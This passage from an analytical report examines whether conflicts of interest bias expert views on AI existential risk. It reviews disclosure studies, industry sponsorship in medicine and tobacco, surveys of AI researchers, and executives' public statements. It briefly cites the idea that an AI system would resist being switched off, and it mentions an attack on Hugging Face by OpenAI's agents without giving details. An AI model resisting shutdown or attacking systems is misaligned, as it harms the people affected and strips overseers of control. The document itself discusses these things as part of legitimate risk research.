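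The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) again found that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran their own coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They also concluded that mandatory disclosure can make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, but argue that the experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They may be right, although Cain has an interest in defending his earlier finding.

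Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount an adviser's advice, such as institutional investors who repeatedly deal with the same kind of adviser. He does not claim that disclosure usually backfires. Most people who hear an AI executive admit to a financial interest don't have that kind of experience.

### Who pays for the study

Stock ratings from the 1990s show how a strong interest can affect professional advice. Many analysts' employers were seeking business from the companies whose shares the analysts rated. Cain reports that analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and about fifty by the end of the decade. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy". Under these conditions, an investor could learn very little from a "buy"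 but much more from a "sell", as with the shareholder's warning in the worked example.

Medicine has far more data, because journals usually publish who paid for a trial. The largest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), an update of an earlier review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on medical treatments. Lundh and colleagues searched for papers published up to 2015 and found 75 that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, and earlier reviews had reached the same or similar results.

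Lundh and colleagues report that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

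Standard measures of trial quality do not explain these gaps. Sponsored studies scored about as well as others on how they allocated patients to treatments and followed them up, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A company could instead gain its advantage before the trial starts, for example by comparing its drug with a weak rival. It could also choose to fund trials of drugs that already look promising, a selection effect that would not make the results less true.

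In sponsored studies, the written conclusions also agreed with the study's own findings less often than in other studies (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Selection of promising drugs does not easily explain this, because it would change the findings but not how accurately the authors describe them. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when people interpret the data, as it did when students read the testimony about the motorcycle accident.

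More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both percentages may be unusually high because successful trials attract more citations. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding.

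Sponsorship can matter even more when a study depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Analysts in such studies have to decide, for example, how long the benefits last and which patients to include. Every company-sponsored study found that the company's statin was good value, including against competing statins, so it seems unlikely that they were all right.

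The most extreme results come from tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco-industry ties (29 of 31) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of those by authors without such ties (10 of 75). Barnes and Bero found that the link between industry ties and conclusions remained after they allowed for each article's quality, topic, date and whether it was peer reviewed. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who funded them.

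Because passive smoking is harmful, these figures give a real estimate of the kind of number that was made up for the worked example. Authors without industry ties dismissed a real risk with probability 0.13, and authors with ties did so with probability 0.94. Suppose that, without ties, the second group would have judged the evidence as the first did. Then the lie factor λ, the probability that someone dismisses a risk she would otherwise have called serious, is about 0.93, so a reassuring review from an author with industry ties provided almost no evidence of safety.

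This calculation does not show that the authors were dishonest, because tobacco companies could look for scientists who already doubted the danger, just as Ballantyne's attorney looks for suitable witnesses. But the companies also influenced what scientists wrote. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris commissioned a review and encouraged its author to weaken his conclusion that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death.

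### Toxicologists by employer

Studies of published articles cannot show what experts privately believe, and most of the laboratory experiments used people with no expertise. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, came closer to the AI question by comparing risk judgments within one profession. They surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and members of the public about the dangers of chemicals. Toxicologists who worked in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. Slovic and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1995 and again found that toxicologists' judgments varied with their employer.

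The toxicologists in the American survey were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. Their field depends on such predictions because researchers can't deliberately poison people to test a chemical. AI researchers face a similar problem when they reason from today's systems to much more capable ones, as they do in the dispute over the Hugging Face attack.

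The survey does not show what caused the gap, because selection effects or knowledge gained on the job could explain it as well as motivated reasoning could. The same would be true of a gap between AI researchers in companies and universities. But finding no gap would suggest that any effect of working for a company is either small or offset by something else.

### Company money in AI research

Studies of company money in AI itself have mostly measured how much there is and where it goes. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) found that industry's presence among authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

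Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and found increasingly close ties to large technology companies. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential harms. University researchers also wrote many of these papers, so the field's habits may explain the lack of discussion of harm better than its funding does.

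The comparison with tobacco goes back at least to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies use some of the tobacco companies' methods to influence universities. They traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities and found that, of those whose funding they could identify, more than half had taken money from large technology companies at some point. This shows that conflicts of interest are common among academics as well as company staff, so a listener cannot assume that a professor is as independent as the expert in the worked example.

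None of these four studies measured what researchers believe about extinction. They do not show whether company money would make researchers more or less worried about it, since a company might prefer its grantees to describe its products as safe or as immensely powerful. They also leave out the donors who fund much AI safety research because they fear a catastrophe. If funding influences academics, money from these donors could influence them too.

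### How far the findings apply to AI

The effect of interest depends on the setting. The calculation that gives a λ of 0.93 for the tobacco reviews gives about 0.10 for the auditors, whose approval rate rose from 21% to 29%. A reader who applied the tobacco figure to AI experts would ignore almost everything that company researchers say in defence of their work, but would hardly discount it using the auditors' figure. Neither figure comes from a study of AI experts, and both come from unusual conditions. The auditors had only an imaginary client, and the tobacco companies had spent years recruiting sympathetic scientists.

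Ambiguity seems to explain much of the difference between settings, at least for sincere judgments. The auditors' cases had no clear answer, and the value of E-Settle was a matter of opinion. The house advisers had better information, and their private estimates stayed accurate even while they exaggerated in public. No experiment here varied only the ambiguity, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the view of Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, whose 2002 article on accounting is summarised by Management And Accounting Web. They argue that even a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgments, and that people cannot remove the bias by trying.

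By this standard, interest could have a large effect on expert judgments about existential risk from AI, since experts get no feedback on their estimates. The same ambiguity leaves room for motivated reasoning among people who warn of the risk. In the E-Settle experiments, agents who wanted a low price strayed about as far from the professors' figure as those who wanted a high one, so there is no reason to expect bias only among experts who gain by finding AI safe.

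## Surveys of AI researchers, overall and by employer

Both sides could be biased, but that does not show that either is. If self-interest makes AI researchers dismiss existential risk, those who work for AI companies should worry less than those who work at universities. Few surveys compare the two groups, and the evidence from them is weak. Much larger surveys of the whole field are also relevant, because the accusation of self-interest assumes that many AI researchers dismiss the risk.

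### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The largest survey, in October 2023, included 2,778 people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", would exist at some point, and divided 100% probability between five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues chose the other question at random for each respondent from three about human extinction or "similarly permanent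 and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

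The medians make these answers look more different than they are. Respondents seem to have favoured round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents giving at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%.

The first and last rows are better evidence that wording matters. The mean answer was 16.2% for the first question, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes, but only 9% for the last, which assumed that machines will surpass people at everything. That assumption should, if anything, make disaster more likely. Respondents probably gave the worst outcome a smaller number when they had to divide 100% between it and four others.

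AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure. The mean was 18.3%. Because respondents favour round numbers, the doubled median again exaggerates the change in their concern. Across the three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with an average of about 47% in 2023. Expectations about timing changed more clearly. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being possible moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

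The median answer in the 2024 survey was 10%, but respondents disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The estimates do vary widely, but most are still far above those of the best-known sceptics. Even 1% is 100,000 times Ng's estimate of one in 10 million. The median equals the bottom of Hinton's range, although Hinton spoke only of extinction and the survey also counted disempowerment.

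### Other surveys and other definitions of catastrophe

Surveys by other groups have had less alarming results, partly because they define the danger differently. Grace and colleagues summarise several. In a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two of the same conferences, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who work on human language agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were pessimistic.

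AI researchers can be optimistic about AI and still have a sizeable p(doom). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 10% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, and 49% expected it to be good. The poll is small but is one of the few taken since the Hugging Face attack.

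In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see how the group answered and can then revise their answers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the study's 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% if nobody adds further safeguards. This figure matches the AI Impacts median but measures something different. The experts were estimating the chance of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, and the study provides little information about whether humanity will survive. The study also addresses who should act. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by the MIT group, treats an organisation's part in causing a harm, and its ability and duty to prevent it, as components of its responsibility.

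### Why 5% and 3% do not conflict

Sceptics can point to a survey by researchers at University College London, who asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Only 3.4% of the answers, or about 126, named existential risk. Because the question asked only what worried them most, researchers who gave other answers may still take existential risk seriously.

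The conclusion does not follow, because the UCL team asked for people's greatest worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability. Researchers could each put a 5% chance on extinction and be nearly certain that AI will flood public life with false information. If they all named false information as their greatest worry, the UCL team would record no concern about extinction, while AI Impacts would report a median of 5%.

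In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern 11 possible problems deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh, but for each of the 11 problems, more than 30% of respondents thought at least substantial concern was warranted.

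The open question in the UCL survey didn't suggest an answer, but it recorded only one worry per person, and present problems come to mind more readily than hypothetical ones. The AI Impacts question about extinction made people give a number even if they had never thought about it, and some of those who answered 5% may have meant only that they could not rule it out. The UCL result is good evidence that few AI researchers think of extinction first, and the AI Impacts result is good evidence that few would call it impossible.

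### One poll read two ways

People have been misreading polls of AI experts for at least a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence at about one in three. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted this poll, partly because many respondents came from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, so he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. He received 80 replies.

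Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. He combined the last two groups and wrote in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to his headline, the experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

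Two months later, Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had never asked the fellows about a threat. They also pointed out that 75% of the fellows who responded expected superintelligence eventually. An expert who thinks it is 30 years away may still be worried now, for the reason Russell gave in his asteroid example.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll recorded only opinions about timing. Etzioni's headline depended on a further assumption, that a distant danger is not a danger. But the poll did not support the opposite headline either, so Dafoe and Russell had to rely on other evidence, including Müller and Bostrom's poll, to show that experts were worried. Both sides agreed on every percentage but disagreed about how to group the answers, much as the students in the motorcycle lawsuit drew different conclusions from the same testimony.

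### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, complained that AI Impacts asks many of its questions from the point of view of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. A survey that repeatedly mentions human extinction may well make it seem more likely. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked two questions about such outcomes, and that all four wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%. This also answers the complaint that fewer than half of the respondents answered the question that people usually quote. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because the same team wrote all four questions and each mentions extinction. A better reply is that the question about five outcomes offers as many good ones as bad ones, and 38% of respondents still gave at least 10% to the worst.

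Low response rates are a more serious problem. For the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers are more willing to spend time on such a survey, the results exaggerate the field's concern. A simple formula shows by how much. If a fraction r of respondents gave at least 10%, and such people were k times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the field is:

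r / (r + k(1 − r))

When 51% of respondents are worried, the true share among all the researchers surveyed is 34% if the worried were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and 26% if they were three times as likely. If they were only half as likely to reply, perhaps because they thought surveys a waste of time, the true share would be 68%. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could compare groups only by observable characteristics, which don't include the opinions of people who did not reply. Still, the worried would have to be far more likely to reply than everyone else for their true share to be negligible.

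A survey of an audience at Harvard suggests how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers that people at a public event on the subject gave to an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The comparison with the AI Impacts results is loose, because the attendees were not a sample of AI experts and the adapted question asked about "unimpeded" AI advances. But people who spend an evening at an event about AI risk are clearly not typical, and the same may be true of some people who fill in long surveys about it.

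AI Impacts also has its own outlook and donors. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported much AI safety research, and its website promotes the essay *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*. The scrutiny applied to drug companies' research therefore applies here too. These interests could have affected which questions the 2,778 respondents saw and which result appeared in the headline, though they could hardly have changed the answers respondents gave. The UCL team could also choose what to ask, and it chose a question that makes existential risk look marginal. AI Impacts has at least published its code and a reanalysis of the 2023 data, so sceptics can check the analysis.

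Another worry is that respondents contradict themselves. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the 50% date for machines being able to do every job at 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls another answer absurd. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived, though by definition it would already be better at everything. "Better" need not mean "vastly better", so this contradiction is less clear than he suggests, but the gap between the two dates is hard to excuse. People whose forecasts about timing are inconsistent have probably not worked out their p(doom)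 with much care, so the surveys are a better guide to researchers' attitudes than to the size of the risk.

### Whether employers predict opinions

The UCL team found that the share of researchers who named existential risk was similar in academia and industry. If working for a company made people dismiss the risk, a smaller share of industry researchers should have named it. But only about 126 researchers named it in total, so a difference of one percentage point between the groups could easily be due to chance, even though one point is large relative to the 3.4% average. A question about people's greatest worry also cannot distinguish a researcher who puts the risk at zero from one who puts it at 10% but worries more about surveillance.

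Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared opinions more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
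|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

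People in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, which fits the accusation of self-interest. But they were less sceptical than academics on three of the other statements, including the one about safety work. They rejected that statement even more firmly than the AI safety researchers did. Since delay costs companies money, one would expect employers' interests to show up in the answers about safety work if they shaped people's opinions.

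The groups are too small to settle the matter. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked in AI safety. These percentages give whole numbers of people if the total is 86, but not if it is 111. The 86 would be 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight AI safety researchers and seven others. The averages in the table suggest about 55 academics, 14 people in industry and seven AI safety researchers.

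With only 14 people in the industry group, one or two can change the result. If two of them had disagreed that the risks are overstated instead of agreeing, the group's average would have been 3.29, almost the same as the academics'. Given how much answers varied overall, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between industry and academia is about −0.4 to 1.0 points. The data are compatible with no effect of employment, a substantial one, or a small one in the opposite direction. The gap between AI safety researchers and academics is 1.7 points, which is too large to attribute to chance even with only seven safety researchers. It is weak evidence about AI safety researchers in general, however, because most of the seven had taken part in the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, a research programme to which Field also belonged.

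Interviews suggest that company researchers may in some ways expect more dramatic change than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Knowledge gained on the job, selection or motivated reasoning could each explain the difference. The finding counts against the simplest version of the accusation, that a company salary makes people play down everything that could alarm the public.

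Staff at leading AI companies have the largest stakes and are also the hardest to survey. AI Impacts finds researchers through their conference publications, and these companies have published less at those conferences in recent years, so Portfolio reports that their staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 results. Seniority made little difference to answers in 2023, but that does not show whether researchers at OpenAI answer differently from those at universities.

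Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with people who work or have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, several of them spoke openly about human extinction. But Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how common such people are.

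A comparison between companies and universities could miss an interest that both groups share. Many professors also take company money, and both professors and company engineers have built careers on AI and would lose standing if the public came to see it as a menace. If that made both groups equally dismissive of the risk, the surveys would show no gap. The toxicologists described earlier did differ by employer, so such comparisons can sometimes detect the influence of self-interest. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, especially with groups of this size.

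### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Field offers an explanation unrelated to money. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research, so perhaps they dismiss the arguments because they have never properly encountered them. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the term for Russell's point that almost any objective gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on.

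Field's figures for how many experts know the term are inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but a table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The table is more detailed, so 37% is probably the better figure for those who know something about the idea, and the proportion who have heard the term must be at least that high.

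Either figure could overstate the experts' ignorance. In the same table, 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning, although they presumably minimise errors on data routinely. Someone can likewise understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing AI safety researchers' term for it. AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, was much better known, and only a third of respondents had little or no familiarity with it.

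Researchers' lack of concern could also explain their ignorance of AI safety. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about how to control it. And AI safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, so including them in the sample would produce some link between knowledge and concern even if there were none among everyone else.

An experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field ran a small one. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell, one was Bill Joy's older warning about several new technologies, and one was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used for comparison, was an article from the magazine WIRED about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk. If unfamiliarity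 explains why people dismiss the risk, those who read Russell should become more concerned than those who read WIRED.

The design is sound, but dividing 111 people between four passages leaves at most about 28 readers for each, enough to detect only a large effect. A brief passage is also a mild treatment, because readers who already knew the argument would learn nothing new and others might need more than a few minutes to change their minds about existential risk.

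### The culture of the field

Researchers may also dismiss a danger because their colleagues do, or because those warning of it seem like outsiders. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. More than half answered "to a large extent" (44%) or "almost entirely" (11%). This looks like the tribalism Russell complained of, though Grace and colleagues did not specify whose concerns they meant, and many members of the public do misunderstand AI.

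After reading a summary of Russell's argument, without having to judge anyone who believes it, 54% of respondents rated the problem as very important or among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. A cynical explanation could be that they accept the argument until it threatens their own research plans. They might equally believe, as LeCun does, that researchers cannot usefully work on the safety of a kind of machine nobody knows how to build.

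The way AI safety researchers write may contribute to the divide. Field cites Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022 and found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material with less philosophy, written by people from their own field. Much of the early writing on existential risk came from philosophers such as Bostrom, who used thought experiments instead of experimental results. A computer scientist who skipped it may have done so because of preferences common in the profession.

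The share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, which is fast for a change in culture. Industry's share of AI research and of new AI graduates was growing over much the same period, so if company money were the main thing holding concern down, concern should have fallen. The comparison is crude, because AI systems were also becoming more capable and the survey reached different people each time. Money could also have slowed the rise without stopping it. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

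### Selection into AI safety work

The widest gap in Field's table is between AI safety researchers and everyone else. Selection explains at least part of it, because few people would devote their career to preventing a catastrophe they considered impossible. AI safety researchers also rated the statement that existing methods can produce AGI much higher than the other two groups did, and someone who believes that has more reason to enter the field now, whatever it pays. Critics could see the gap as evidence that working on AI safety makes people alarmist, since their jobs depend on the danger being real.

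In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk agreed to publish their estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. These figures don't show what AI experts in general believe, because concern about the risk is the main reason people attend such a meeting.

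Selection alone could explain the difference. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. If people entered AI safety at random from the half who gave at least 10%, their median would be about 25%, the same as at the meeting, even if no donor or colleague changed anyone's mind. The close match is partly luck, since the two surveys asked somewhat different questions more than a year apart, and not everyone at the meeting was an AI researcher. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning among AI safety researchers, but it means that their higher estimates are not by themselves evidence of it.

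Similarly, if an AI company hired only from the half of the field that gave less than 10%, the median among its staff would be about 1%. An outsider comparing them with AI safety researchers would find a gap of 24 percentage points and might well attribute it to the employees' salaries, even though they all held their opinions before they were hired.

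## What people with a stake in AI have said and done

Surveys include few staff of the leading AI companies, and respondents lose nothing by giving their opinions. The public record covers these people better, because it includes what they have said, lobbied for and given up. It grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public two months after Coxon's resignation. The company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

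### Which conclusion would pay

The table shows which conclusion about the risk would benefit each group, judging only by where its money and standing come from. It does not show that anyone has acted on these incentives. Frontier laboratories are the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

| Group | What it has at stake | Conclusion that would pay | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and platform companies, such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft | Sales of chips and computing power | The risk is negligible and development should go fast | Some own shares in a laboratory that warns |
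| Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Investment, customers, recruits, freedom from costly rules | AI is immensely powerful, and safe in careful hands | Talk of extinction could frighten customers and bring in regulators |
| Start-ups betting on other methods, such as LeCun's AMI Labs | Investment in the alternative | Today's methods will never produce AGI | Fear of rivals' systems could also help |
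| Academics | Grants, company money, the standing of their field | AI is important and respectable | Warning and debunking both attract attention |
| Safety organisations funded by donors | Donations, jobs, influence | The risk is serious, but more work can reduce it | Donors may own shares in laboratories |
| Authors and campaigners | Readers, members, donations | Whatever their audience already believes | Both sides have an audience |

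Hardly anyone in the table gains from the conclusion that catastrophe is certain. A laboratory that believed this would have nothing to sell, and a safety organisation would have nothing to offer its donors. Both benefit most if people believe that the danger is serious but solvable, and that they are the ones to solve it. Listeners therefore have some reason to be wary of this view as well as of flat denials.

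Business ties also link people in different groups. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI by 2029. Musk used to call Anthropic's model Claude "evil", but he reversed his opinion of the company in July 2026, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. By then Anthropic was becoming one of his largest customers, so self-interest could explain the reversal, but not his belief that AI might destroy humanity, which he had been stating for about a decade before the deal.

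### Executives who warn and executives who reassure

The simplest accusation is that the AI industry dismisses the risk because it profits from AI. For *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked what executives had said. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Among the people then heading the largest technology companies, Lovely found only Musk saying explicitly that AI poses an existential risk.

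Most of the others played down the risk or avoided the subject. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical" when asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it.

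Microsoft's executives were less consistent. Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon, but a reader of Lovely's article pointed to an interview from that February in which he called runaway AI "a real problem" if it happened. The company's chief technology officer signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

The split was much the same in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, in the Financial Express, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amazon said it did not see a choice between progress and safety, and did not support an industry-wide slowdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took the safety concerns more seriously than Nadella had in 2023.

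Huang was the most dismissive. In an interview described in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he said that such predictions were irresponsible and had no basis in science. He put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%, and he wants development to go "as fast as we can", according to Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. Even Ng's estimate is above zero, though it covers a longer period. Nvidia sells chips to most of the laboratories that would have to slow down, and it is hard to imagine its chief executive saying anything else in public, so his dismissal is little evidence for or against the risk. His microwave comparison deserves an answer regardless of who makes it, but it is easy to answer because a microwave oven doesn't look for ways to achieve an objective.

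The industry as a whole therefore does not dismiss the risk. The companies that sell chips and computing power mostly dismiss it, which fits the table. Selection could also explain this, because people who expected AI to transform the world, for good or ill, had a reason to found AI laboratories, while most heads of older technology companies reached their positions by selling something else. Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, both gain when Google does well, but Hassabis has warned more plainly, which suggests that shareholdings don't fully explain what people say about the risk.

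Altman has spoken publicly about extinction from AI both before and after he acquired a large stake in it. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs. Lovely suspects that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation changed what Altman was willing to say, but allows that Altman may have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop.

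The change could reflect motivated reasoning, deliberate misstatement or knowledge gained on the job. In September 2026, Altman had more at stake than ever, yet he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down. Either his interests no longer inclined him to reassure people, or something else outweighed them, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

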